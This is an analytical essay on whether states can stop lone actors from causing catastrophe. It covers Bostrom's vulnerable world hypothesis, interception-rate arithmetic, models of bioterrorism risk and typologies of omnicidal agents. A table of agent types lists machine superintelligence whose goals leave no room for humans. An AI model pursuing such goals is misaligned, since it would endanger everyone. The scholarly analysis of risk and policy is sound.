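# Can states stop individuals from causing a catastrophe? The assumption of weak control in existential-risk governance

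## The claim that states cannot reliably stop individuals

The weak-control assumption is the claim that current states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a grave crime. It is a premise in many arguments about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. These arguments hold that if a technology let one person kill millions, governments would have to stop everyone who tried to use it that way, which no government can do now. Writers who accept the premise have proposed wider surveillance, licences for dangerous equipment and early limits on some kinds of research.

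The weak-control assumption is about preventive policing, which means detecting and stopping an illegal act before someone carries it out, and not about how well a state punishes people afterwards. The assumption can hold even where the police do their work well, because they can keep a crime rare without making it virtually impossible. A country of 60 million people with one murder a year for every 100,000 inhabitants has 600 murders a year, and most people would call it safe. The state can tolerate that rate because each murder harms a few people and the courts can punish the killers afterwards. If each of those 600 acts destroyed a city, the country would not survive, even though the police had become no worse at their jobs.

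### Force and prevention in older theories of the state

Political theorists have long treated control of violence as central to the state, without requiring the state to prevent every violent act. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), began from the observation that the weakest person can kill the strongest, by secret plotting or by joining with others. His remedy was a common power that everybody fears, and he listed fear of death first among the passions that incline people to peace. He did not think the remedy complete, noting that people who live under laws, with armed officers "to revenge all injuries", still lock their doors at night. In a later chapter he added that where the common power is too weak to keep people secure, they will rely on their own strength, and may lawfully do so. Max Weber, in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), defined the state as a community that successfully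 claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. He explained that others have the right to use force only as far as the state permits. A state can meet this definition and still fail to stop a determined killer, because nobody takes a murder for a legitimate use of force.

Hobbes's remedy does not work on people who do not fear death. For most of history this mattered little to the survival of a society, because such a person could kill only a limited number of people. *The Future of Violence* (2015), by Wittes and Blum, considers what happens when that limit disappears. Enlightenment theorists justified the liberal state as a bargain in which people give up some liberty to a body that can protect them. Wittes and Blum feared that networked computers, biotechnology and robotics might spread the means of attack so widely that the Leviathan would be left "toothless".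 According to a review of the book from American University, they still expect the nation-state to be a primary actor in security.

### The semi-anarchic default condition

The best-known version of the worry comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. In its more careful form, it says that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition.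 A world is in that condition if it has three features:

1. *Limited capacity for preventive policing.* States lack real-time surveillance and interception good enough to put illegal acts, particularly acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly reject, beyond the reach of everyone on their soil. The standard is that such an act should be "virtually impossible" for any individual or small group.
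2. *Limited capacity for global governance.* The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems or protect global commons, particularly where states see vital security interests at stake.
3. *Diverse motivations.* Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

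The weak-control assumption is the first feature on its own, and its wording sets a very high bar for states. Surveillance and interception have to work in real time, so a state that solves every crime within a week falls short. They also have to work against any individual or small group, so a state that stops nearly all of them falls short too. The 99 per cent clause narrows the task, because Bostrom is mainly concerned with acts that almost everyone abhors. A state could prevent those acts while enforcing its tax code or drug laws rather badly.

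No existing state meets this bar, as Bostrom says in a note on the word "anarchy". Scholars of international relations use the word for the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom uses it more broadly, for a condition that comes in degrees and exists "at the bottom" as well as "at the top", because even highly functional states cannot perfectly regulate what individuals do. He points out that states everywhere try to prevent rape and murder, yet both still happen. He adds that the consequences could grow vastly if individuals gained much greater destructive power.

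The example of murder shows that state control is imperfect, but it is weaker evidence of how often states would fail to prevent mass destruction. Someone can commit murder on impulse, with a kitchen knife, and give the police no warning. A plot that needs special materials and months of work gives them far more to find, although the people who attempt mass destruction may also be more careful. A state's failure rate against murder could therefore be much higher or lower than its failure rate against mass destruction.

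A second difficulty is that the first two parts of the definition describe a civilization mostly by what it lacks, as the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) remarks in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. A very loose state and a very strict one both have "limited capacity" if neither achieves near-perfect prevention, even though the strict one might stop ten times as many plots. Bostrom treats anarchy as a matter of degree in a note, and his hypothesis speaks of "sufficiently" leaving the condition, but he says that how far is sufficient depends on the particular danger. Knowing that the world is in the semi-anarchic default condition is therefore not enough by itself to determine how much more policing would be needed.

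Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than 50 per cent in global GDP that lasts for more than a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, most of which came back within a few years. The threshold is well short of extinction. Bostrom chose it because he was asking what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, and he thought region-wide destruction might already qualify. He calls the stronger claim, that the default outcome is extinction or permanent blighting of humanity's future, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis. Anyone who cites the weak-control assumption in an argument about extinction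 therefore also has to show that the default outcome would be extinction and not just devastation.

### "Easy nukes" and the Type-1 vulnerability

To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom supposes instead that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one.

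Bostrom then considers how the authorities might respond. Szilard first tries secrecy, but to persuade colleagues not to publish he has to explain the danger, and each explanation spreads the dangerous knowledge. He and Einstein convince President Roosevelt, and the government bans nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. Some of the dismissed physicists work out the reason for the ban, and scientists abroad make the same discovery independently. The government then tries to restrict the materials. Metal is too useful to give up. The police can confiscate glass and batteries, but glass shards lie everywhere and some people have hidden a supply. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists and people who are merely curious destroy many cities. Survivors leave the towns and live without electricity or glass, under informers, constant police raids and on-the-spot executions for possessing banned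 materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order collapses into civil wars fought with nuclear weapons.

Bostrom's story removes, one after another, the things that make real prevention manageable. A control point is a scarce material, tool, service or skill that an attacker needs and that a state can watch or withhold. Fissile material is a control point in the real world, and it has mattered a great deal. Nielsen estimates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 if someone could convert electricity into it efficiently, compared with more than $20 billion in today's money for the Manhattan Project. He also recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, told the writer John McPhee of a way to make a crude weapon so simple that he preferred not to describe it. The weapon still required plutonium, which nobody knows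 an easy way to make. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no non-state group has ever had one. Bostrom's story assumes that this control point does not exist, so the authorities in it can only monitor people.

"Easy nukes" is a stipulation and cannot be evidence that any such technology exists. Bostrom uses it to isolate a type of danger he calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The easier a technology is to use, the less destructive it has to be to create this vulnerability, as he illustrates with three cases.

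| Case | What an attacker needs | What one success does | Type-1 vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy nukes | One unskilled person, one afternoon | Sets off a portable thermonuclear weapon | Yes |
| Moderately easy nukes | Five semi-skilled people, one year | Sets off one bulky device of a few kilotons | Perhaps not |
| Moderately easy bio-doom | Five semi-skilled people, one year | Kills billions from a single release | Yes |

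The attackers' task is the same in the second and third cases, and so is the police's. In the second, most cities would probably survive, though a well-resourced group such as Aum Shinrikyo (the Japanese sect that sought nuclear and biological weapons in the 1990s) would become much more dangerous. In the third, Bostrom expects civilization to last only a few years. The attackers would not have to work together. With easy nukes, devastation would require the destruction of hundreds of cities, and Bostrom finds it plausible that hundreds of people would each independently choose to destroy at least one. Whether he is right depends on how large the apocalyptic residual is and how many of its members could succeed.

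The definition of a Type-1 vulnerability includes weak control. A device that might ruin a world with loose policing might be manageable with very tight policing, so a technology's physics alone doesn't make it a Type-1 vulnerability.

Other dangers on Bostrom's list do not depend on weak policing of individuals. In a "safe first strike" world, a state can destroy its enemy's nuclear forces by attacking first, and each side fears that the other will do so. These incentives would move ordinary leaders, and a government with perfect control of its own citizens would still face them. In a much worse version of global warming, millions of people would each do a little damage for ordinary reasons. The state would not have to catch everyone in advance, because emissions build up slowly, courts can fine polluters afterwards, and it hardly matters if a few escape. Prevention has to be close to perfect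 only where one person, or a handful, can do intolerable harm in a single act.

### Three senses of "default"

Bostrom uses "default" without separating three possible meanings. It can mean how well states police individuals now, a forecast that policing will stay roughly the same unless somebody deliberately changes it, or the baseline of doing nothing against which we judge a policy. Evidence for one of these need not support the others.

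The claim is hard to dispute as a description. Ordinary crime figures are enough to show that no state comes near the standard Bostrom sets.

The forecast is much less secure, and Bostrom himself gives some of the best reasons to doubt it. He sees a fast and robust trend towards states that can monitor their citizens in the physical world, because cameras, storage and automated analysis keep getting cheaper. He is less sure about monitoring online, given the spread of encryption and anonymity tools. He thinks society might drift into near-total transparency because each step is convenient. States might also act once a danger became plain. In the "easy nukes" story, the public would strongly support extreme measures after losing a few great cities. Bostrom replies that a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, while the interval between a dangerous discovery and its first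 misuse could be as short as hours or days. That is a serious answer, but it rests on a guess about how fast dangers will arrive and institutions will move, and today's murder rate is not evidence about either.

The case for a new surveillance programme also depends on what it is compared with. If the alternative is today's policing, continued indefinitely, the programme gets credit for preventing every catastrophe that today's policing would allow, and blame for every loss of privacy. If monitoring is going to spread anyway, the fair comparison is between a carefully designed system and one that governments build hastily in a crisis. Bostrom makes this second comparison when he suggests that a well-intentioned project started in calm times might forestall a worse one started in a crisis.

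Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply in the same journal, objects to a different part of the baseline. He points out that all three features of the condition matter only after a dangerous technology exists, and that the baseline treats invention itself as close to random. He thinks this comes near to begging the question, because a society that could map dangerous technologies in advance might steer research away from them and have less need to police their users. The objection is a little unfair to Bostrom, who drops the pure urn model when he discusses slowing some technologies and speeding up others, and who allows that a ball's texture may give a clue to its colour. Still, Ćirković is right that "technological development continues" can mean several things, and an argument that takes it to mean undirected research has already set aside some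 of the alternatives to policing.

### What Bostrom does and does not claim

Bostrom regards the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen approves of leaving the question open, and uses an imaginary planet to show why the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety. The planet has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, each grain sealed in a thin coat of oxide. Its inhabitants would hardly ever see a fire, and they would find the idea of one that burned their whole world absurd until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. After that, almost anyone could start such a fire. The example shows that such a world is possible, but not how likely it is that Earth has a similar undiscovered danger.

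He also offers a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", according to which humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach such capabilities, even if it stays semi-anarchic. He sees a continuum of positions between the two. The weak-control assumption is compatible with all of them, because a person can believe both that states will never stop every determined individual and that no technology will ever make this failure fatal.

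Bostrom says that his analysis gives a pro tanto reason (one that other reasons may outweigh) to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not judge whether the reasons for these measures outweigh the reasons against them.

Critics often read Bostrom as claiming more than he did. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay defending political liberty and technological progress, quotes the words "pro tanto" but then discusses "Bostrom's plan". It also says he believes that even a small credence in the hypothesis requires continuous surveillance of everyone on Earth, although the reason he gives weakens as the probability falls. And it quotes his remark that it would be "unacceptable" for even a single state to go without such controls as though it applied to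 black balls in general, when he was writing about a biological technology that could kill billions through a single malicious use.

The reading has some basis. Bostrom says that a general capacity to deal with black balls that put mass destruction in anyone's hands would need ubiquitous, real-time, worldwide surveillance, and he sketches a possible scheme for monitoring whole populations. He suggests starting with far more modest measures: better tracking of key biological materials and equipment, background checks for staff in certain laboratories, and stricter rules on whom biotechnology suppliers may sell to. He warns that these would cover only some of the dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

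## How reliable prevention would have to be

Bostrom's standard for policing is that a grave crime should be "virtually impossible". He gives no number, but one can be estimated with simple arithmetic. The required reliability depends mostly on how many people would try and how many successes the world could survive, and it varies greatly with both.

### From attempts to a required interception rate

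Start with the number of serious attempts in a year:

*attempts per year = population × share willing × share able × attempts per such person per year*

"Able" here means that the person would succeed if nobody intervened, so people who would bungle the job do not count. The police stop some share of the attempts (the interception rate) and the rest succeed:

*successes per year = attempts per year × (1 − interception rate)*

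If the attempts are independent of one another and come at a steady rate, the chance of getting through T years without a single success is:

*chance of no success = exp(−successes per year × T)*

Here exp(−x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −x. The chance shrinks so fast because the police have to stop every attempt. A force that stops 99 per cent of attempts has only a 0.03 per cent chance of stopping 800 in a row. In a note, Bostrom makes the general point that if many actors could each take some step alone, the probability that somebody takes it approaches 1 as their number grows.

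Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" willing to cause a catastrophe whatever the punishment. He gives no data for this figure, and uses it to show that a tiny share of humanity can still be a large number of people. In a world of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000. If, purely for illustration, 1 per cent of those 8,000 were able to carry out the attack, and each of those 80 people tried once in ten years, there would be 8 attempts a year.

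| Interception rate | Successes per year | Median wait for the first success | Chance of a century without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 month | Practically zero |
| 90% | 0.8 | 10 months | Practically zero |
| 99% | 0.08 | 9 years | 0.03% |
| 99.9% | 0.008 | 87 years | 45% |
| 99.99% | 0.0008 | 870 years | 92% |

For a 90 per cent chance of a century without a successful attempt, the expected number of successes over that century must be no more than about 0.105. With 800 attempts in that time, only about one in 7,600 could succeed, so states would have to stop about 99.987 per cent of them. A police force that stopped 99 per cent of plots would seem excellent by ordinary standards, but in this example it would probably fail within a decade.

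The example also assumes that the danger lasts a century, but Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as things that can close as well as open, for instance when somebody develops an affordable defence. The required rate would fall to about 99.87 per cent if the danger lasted ten years, and to about 98.7 per cent if it lasted one year.

The share of willing people who are able to carry out the attack can matter far more. Suppose it is one in a million instead of one in a hundred. With the same 8,000 willing people, the expected number who are also able is 0.008, so most of the time there is nobody in the world to stop. The expected number of attempts over a century is 0.08, and the chance that none succeeds is about 92 per cent even with no policing. Changing this one share reduces the required reliability of prevention from near-perfect to zero, and nobody can observe the share for a technology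 that does not exist yet.

Multiplying the two shares also assumes that willingness and ability are unrelated. If people with the right skills were a tenth as likely as others to want a massacre, the 8 attempts a year would become 0.8, and the required interception rate would drop to 99.87 per cent. If people who wanted a massacre set out to acquire the skills, the required rate would rise.

The interception rate in these calculations is a world average, so weak prevention in even a small country can bring it below the required level. Suppose that one state did no preventive policing, that every other state stopped every plot, and that potential attackers were spread evenly across the world's population. At 8 attempts a year worldwide, the unpoliced state would use up the whole allowance for failure if it had only about a million inhabitants. This arithmetic is behind Bostrom's remark that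 even one state without adequate controls would be unacceptable if a single malicious use of a technology could kill billions. If attackers could move to the unpoliced state, its population would hardly matter.

### One success or hundreds

All of this assumes that a single success is enough for devastation. Suppose instead that each success destroys one city, and that devastation would take 300 destroyed cities within a century. With the same 8 attempts a year, the expected number of successes could be as high as about 278 and still leave a 90 per cent chance of staying below 300. The police would therefore need to stop only about 65 per cent of attempts. A city would still be lost roughly every four months, but this would avoid the particular outcome that the vulnerable world hypothesis is about.

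With a technology like Bostrom's "easy nukes", however, more than 1 per cent of the willing would be able to build a bomb. If all 8,000 could, and each still tried once in ten years, there would be 800 attempts a year, and the police would have to stop about 99.65 per cent of them to keep losses below 300 cities. If the technology were just as easy to use and one success were enough for a catastrophe, the police could miss only about one attempt in 760,000.

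### Cooper's argument and Sotos's model

Two papers apply the same worry to whole civilizations to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilizations in a galaxy with so many stars. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), Cooper proposed that every species that reaches its space-faring age almost immediately uses its computers to reverse-engineer its own genetics, and that some individual then designs a pathogen that kills everyone. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), John Sotos modelled a similar danger mathematically.

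The arithmetic is more complicated if a pathogen kills many people but not everyone. Suppose there are 10 billion people, each with a 1 in 10 million chance per year of releasing a pathogen that kills half the population. That means 1,000 attacks a year at first, but there could still be people alive thousands of years later, because each attack also kills potential attackers. If the population does not grow back, the average wait for the next attack doubles every time. The first attack comes after about nine hours on average. Ten attacks take about a year and leave some 10 million people. Twenty-three attacks take about 8,400 years and leave about 1,200 people. If attacks kept coming at 1,000 a year regardless of population, the same 23 would take little more than a week. For nearly all of the 8,400 years, then, only a small fraction of the original population would be alive, and the civilization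 would probably pass Bostrom's threshold for devastation on the first day.

Sotos's model avoids this complication by treating a single success as the end. It has two parameters. One describes how deadly a civilization's biotechnology is, in effect the number of people it enables to end the civilization. The other describes the civilization's "psychosociology", in effect how likely each of those people is to do it in a given year. Call them E and P. The chance that nobody does it in y years is (1 − P) raised to the power E × y, which is very nearly exp(−E × P × y). This puts a ceiling on the mean lifespan, L:

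*L < 1 / (E × P)*

In Sotos's model, L is the lifespan of a civilization. It is also a term in the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilizations are sending out signals. The median lifespan in years is about 0.69 / (E × P), where E is the number of people able to cause the catastrophe and P is the chance per year that each of them tries. In the first worked example, E is 80 million and P is 1 in 10 million, so without policing L is less than an eighth of a year. The model has no separate term for policing, so a state that intercepts plots has to be represented by a lower value of P.

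He used data from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, to inform the biotechnology parameter, and concluded that human civilization has a median survival time of decades to centuries, even with optimistic values for the other parameter. A median of 100 years means that E × P is about 0.007. If 1,000 people had the ability, that would mean each had about a 1 in 144,000 chance per year of using it. If a million people had it, the chance would be about 1 in 144 million each. If a technology gives ten times as many people the ability, the average chance that each person uses it must fall to a tenth for the civilization to last as long.

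The value of E is the weakest part of the result. Publication records can show how many people work with relevant techniques, but not how many could make a pathogen that ends a civilization, and today that number may be zero. P is also an assumption. The inequality is mathematically sound if E and P stay constant, but the estimate of "decades to centuries" is only as reliable as the values used for them.

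Sotos also applied the calculation to civilizations on other worlds. If they all had the same median lifespan, half would survive that long, a quarter twice that long, and only about one in 10^24 would survive 80 times that long. He considers this compatible with the "Great Filter", the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever prevents dead matter from turning into civilizations that spread through space. The calculation assumes that all civilizations develop advanced biotechnology before they colonize other stars on a large scale, and that none ever reduces its risk to nearly zero.

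The absence of any sign of alien civilizations is not evidence that E × P is high. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) argues that, given a proper treatment of scientific uncertainty, it is not at all unlikely that humans are alone in the galaxy, or even in the observable universe. If so, there are no missing civilizations to explain, and the paper calls pessimism about human survival based on the paradox "unfounded". It also points out that self-destruction would have to be extremely reliable to explain the absence, since the puzzle would remain almost unchanged if only 99 per cent of civilizations destroyed themselves.

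### Why halving the number of attackers might help so little

In Sotos's model, halving P doubles the ceiling on a civilization's lifespan. Bostrom suggests that a similar change, halving the apocalyptic residual, might reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, leaving aside any indirect effects. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive a future technology would be, or therefore how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. He proposes a roughly log-uniform prior over that number, which treats it as about equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, or 100 and 1,000.

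He does not spell out the calculation, but it is short. Suppose that R people would use the technology successfully, and that devastation takes K successes. If the technology is a Type-1 vulnerability, K is no larger than R. Halving R prevents devastation only if K happens to lie between R/2 and R. On a log-uniform prior every doubling is equally likely to contain K, and there are log₂(R) doublings between 1 and R. Halving the number of attackers removes one of them:

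*reduction in risk = 1 / log₂(R)*

This is 10 per cent for 1,000 attackers and 5 per cent for a million, so Bostrom's range fits any number of attackers between 1,000 and a million. For the 8,000 attackers implied by one person in a million, the figure is 7.7 per cent.

Bostrom uses this argument against trying to change people's motives, but it applies just as well to policing, because stopping half of the attacks has the same effect as halving the number of attackers. With 8,000 attackers and the same prior, intercepting 90 per cent of attacks reduces the risk by about 26 per cent, intercepting 99 per cent reduces it by about 51 per cent, and intercepting 99.9 per cent reduces it by about 77 per cent. Imperfect policing looks better here than in the earlier table, where one successful attack was always enough to cause a catastrophe. A state might conceivably cut successful attacks by a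 factor of a thousand, but Bostrom doubts that anything short of re-engineering human nature worldwide could reduce the number of attackers that much.

The prior is less well supported. Bostrom argues that if a technology lets an average individual kill at least a million people, it may be roughly as likely that the individual could kill a million, 10 million, 100 million, a billion, or everyone. His definition of devastation requires about 1.2 billion deaths, so K, the number of successful attacks required, would be about 1,200, 120, 12, 2 and 1 in these five cases. All five end in devastation whether there are 8,000 successful attackers or 4,000, so halving the number doesn't reduce the risk. Halving could reduce the risk by 5 or 10 per cent with that many attackers only if the prior included technologies that kill far fewer than a million people per attack. Real technologies may also be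 spread less evenly than the prior assumes. A bomb harms only the people within its reach, while a contagious pathogen spreads by itself, so K might tend to be either one or many hundreds.

The small benefit also depends on there being many attackers. In the example where only one willing person in a million was able, the risk over a century was 7.7 per cent, and halving the number of willing people would cut it to 3.9 per cent. Bostrom allows for a similar case, in which a dangerous technology is new and perhaps only specialists in a certain type of laboratory can use it. He thinks closer screening of applicants could then make "a meaningful dent" in the risk. If there were 10,000 such specialists and one person in a million were willing, the chance that at least one specialist was willing would be about 1 per cent, and halving the rate would halve that chance.

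A government that did not know which of these situations it was in would gain little from policing unless it stopped almost every attempt. If it thought the two worked examples equally likely, its chance of a century without a successful attempt would be about 46 per cent with no policing. Nearly all of that chance comes from the example in which hardly anyone is able to cause a catastrophe. Stopping 99 per cent of attempts would raise the chance only to 50 per cent, while stopping 99.987 per cent would raise it to 95 per cent.

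### Copycats, groups and learning

The exponential formula treats attempts as independent and occurring at a fixed rate, but real attackers copy each other, work together and learn from failures.

Bostrom expects that one nuclear attack by an individual would lead to imitation, because the act would become a "culturally salient affordance" everywhere, something people know they could do. If each attempt prompted an average of 0.5 more, the total number of attempts would double. At 0.9, the total would be ten times as high, and at 1 or more, attempts would keep multiplying until something else stopped them. Imitation matters most for weapons that destroy one city at a time, because hundreds of attacks might come within months and overwhelm a police force that could have handled them over decades. It matters less where one success is enough to cause the catastrophe, because only failed attempts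 would leave anyone to imitate them.

The required interception rate can also be lower when attempts resemble each other. Suppose the 800 attempts in a century came in 80 batches of ten, with every attacker in a batch following the same recipe, so that the police stopped either all ten or none. The police would then have to succeed 80 times instead of 800, and the required rate would fall from 99.987 to about 99.87 per cent. But if the attackers were using city-destroying bombs, each failure would destroy ten cities.

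Group plots change several inputs at once. If the 80 willing and able people in the example worked in teams of five, and each team tried once in ten years, there would be 1.6 attempts a year and the required prevention rate would be about 99.93 per cent. Teams are also easier to find. If each member had a 30 per cent chance of giving the plot away, the chance of exposure would rise from 30 per cent for a lone attacker to 83 per cent for a team of five. But team members can pool their skills, so some people who could never succeed alone would count as able.

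Ability is a matter of degree. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of independent steps, with a few powerful actors and many weak ones. In this model, when the chain is long, a powerful actor is more likely to be responsible for a successful attack, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. To illustrate, suppose a strong group has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step and a lone amateur has a 50 per cent chance, and there are 100 amateurs for every strong group. With ten steps, the strong group is between three and four times as likely to succeed as all 100 amateurs together. With three steps, the amateurs can expect about 17 times as many successes as the group. A tool that removes steps could therefore increase the number of successful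 attacks far faster than it increases the number of people who want to attempt one.

Montague (2023) says Sandberg and Nelson argued that weak actors, as a class, make up most of the danger. That description fits their result only when the chain of steps is short. Montague also notes their caveat that one step much harder than the others might invalidate their conclusion about who poses the greatest threat. Such a step would hold back nearly everyone who lacked a way past it, however easy the other steps became.

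Learning matters even more over long periods. If the rate of attempts and the interception rate are constant, and the interception rate is below 100 per cent, an attack will eventually succeed. In the first example, with 99.99 per cent of attempts stopped, the chance of lasting 10,000 years without a successful attack is 0.03 per cent. Eventual success is no longer certain if the police keep improving. If they began by stopping 99 per cent of attempts and halved their failure rate every ten years, the expected number of successful attacks over all future time would be about 1.2. The chance that none ever happened would be about 32 per cent, compared with 0.03 per cent for a single century without improvement. If instead the attackers improved, so that a failure rate of 0.01 per cent doubled every ten years, the chance of a century without a successful attack would fall from 92 per cent to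 less than one in 100,000. Police usually learn a good deal from the attacks they fail to stop, but where one successful attack is enough to devastate civilization, they would have to learn from failed plots instead.

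## How many people would try and how many could succeed

How reliable prevention has to be depends on how many people would try to cause a catastrophe and how many of them could succeed. Nobody has measured either number. The evidence comes from a small set of plots, nearly all of which fell far short of their plotters' aims. Writers have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

### Who might want to

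Writers on existential risk have described dangerous technologies in detail, but for a long time most of them lumped the possible users together as "terrorists" or "psychopaths". Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, tried to distinguish between these people by asking who would press a button that destroyed the world if everyone on Earth had one. Anyone who pressed it to cause extinction would have to accept their own death and want everyone else to die too.

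Most terrorists would not try to cause a global catastrophe. Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?* that the Irish Republican Army could not have won Northern Ireland by wrecking global society. Suicide bombers die so that their own group can survive. Someone who wanted to kill everyone would have to be willing both to die and to kill all others, but someone who wanted only to cripple civilization permanently would not have to meet both conditions. Torres identifies five types of agent that might deliberately cause human extinction or permanently cripple civilization.

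| Type of agent | Why it might act | Torres's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Machine superintelligence | Its goals leave no room for humans | None so far |
| Idiosyncratic actors | Private grievance or hatred | The Columbine school shooters (1999); Marvin Heemeyer, who demolished buildings in his Colorado town with an armoured bulldozer (2004) |
| Ecoterrorists | They think nature would be better off without humans, or without industry | James Lee, who held hostages at the Discovery Channel (2010); Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber |
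| Religious terrorists | They think the world must end before it can be saved | Aum Shinrikyo; Islamic State |
| Rogue states | They want conquest, and it ends in permanent tyranny | North Korea, if it ever came to rule the world |

These cases show that people with the relevant hatreds exist, but we can only guess whether they would have pressed the button. The Columbine shooters planted bombs that could have killed all 488 students in the school cafeteria, and Torres thinks they would have destroyed the world if they had been able to. Torres may be right, but the shooters attacked people at their own school. Residents who sympathized with Heemeyer said he took care not to hurt anyone. Torres also finds no notable group that has combined a wish to kill everyone else with a wish to die. In 1997, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves but harmed no one else. Aum Shinrikyo killed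 outsiders but expected its own members to survive.

Torres expects apocalyptic terrorism and ecoterrorism to grow as climate change and the loss of species strain societies, and cites polls showing that apocalyptic beliefs are already common. In one, 41 per cent of Americans thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. Such polls are weak evidence of danger, because most people who expect the end of the world only wait for it. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) count as a threat only the activist minority who believe that they must bring about the end themselves.

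Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that, among 8 billion people, at least a handful want to exterminate humanity, whether out of despair, delusion or some private philosophy. But a person working alone would find this much harder than a group would. The members of a group generally need a shared goal, and therefore a shared ideology, and few ideologies imply that everyone should be killed. They find three candidates: the belief that a corrupt world must perish to make way for a better one, extreme environmentalism, and a strong form of negative utilitarianism, the moral view that what matters is reducing suffering.

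RISE, which two college students founded in Chicago in the early 1970s, planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small group of enlightened people. It collapsed when recruits went to the police. The people most likely to want to kill off humanity are on their own, and those who look for help have to reveal the plan to people who may not share their aim.

When Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote, no violent group or individual had explicitly adopted negative utilitarianism. In May 2025 a man who held the related view that it is wrong to bring people into the world bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He was the only person who died. The attack shows that someone can act violently on such a philosophy, though this man used an ordinary bomb against a single building.

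A later reassessment, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023), classifies agents by goal as well as motive. The goals are to kill a large part of humanity, to destroy civilization, to set off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and to cause extinction. An attacker with any of these goals might cross Bostrom's threshold for devastation, so counting only the people who want everyone dead, themselves included, underestimates the apocalyptic residual.

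The same work discusses Luke Kemp's question of which actors would bear most responsibility for a global catastrophe. His "Agents of Doom" are mainly powerful states, armed forces and companies, which build the dangerous things and mostly do not want to destroy anything. Torres thinks the two approaches belong together. If Kemp is right about where most of the danger lies, better policing of individuals would leave most of it in place, since police forces do not control their own government's arsenal.

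### Pinker's shrinking fractions

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the people who worry Torres are too few and too inept to threaten civilization. In *Enlightenment now*, Pinker (2018) describes the danger as a series of ever smaller fractions. Some people want to commit mass murder, and some of that "genocidal sliver" could make an effective biological or cyber weapon. Some of their schemes would succeed, and a few of those would end civilization rather than cause a disaster "after which life goes on".

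Pinker multiplies the same quantities that determine the required interception rate, plus one for the severity of the result. Bostrom's guess of one in a million implies 8,000 willing people. If 1 in 100 of them is competent, 1 in 10 of the competent would succeed, and 1 in 100 of the successes would end civilization, the expected number of people who would end civilization is 0.08. The three fractions are invented, and Pinker gives no figures of his own, but the example shows why he finds the product reassuring.

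However, only the first of his fractions describes what people want, and the others depend largely on the technology. If an amateur could kill billions of people in an afternoon, those others would all be close to one, and the answer would go back up to nearly 8,000. Pinker's argument gives good reason to think that hardly anyone could do this today, but much less reason for confidence about a technology that takes no competence to use.

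Some evidence supports his view that few people want senseless destruction. Anyone who does could already attack a crowd with a car or a kitchen knife, but such attacks are rare, which is partly why they make headlines. But this evidence doesn't cover people who would act only if they could cause far greater destruction. Torres gives the example of negative utilitarians, who might become dangerous only once world-destroying technology was widely available. Someone who wants to end all suffering has no reason to carry out a knife attack, which would only add to it.

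Pinker has documented long declines in violence across whole societies. In *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* (2017), the security writer Bruce Schneier objects that these trends don't address his concern, which is "the most extreme person with the most extreme technology". He says Pinker is betting that the trend lines for morality and danger will not cross.

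A modest improvement in the average person could still greatly reduce the number of dangerous people. Suppose that a disposition to mass violence followed a bell curve, and that one person in a million lay beyond some danger threshold. If the average moved half a standard deviation away from that threshold, the share beyond it would fall to about one in 13 million. But nobody knows whether the disposition follows a bell curve that far from the average, and people whose violence comes from delusion might not respond to social progress at all.

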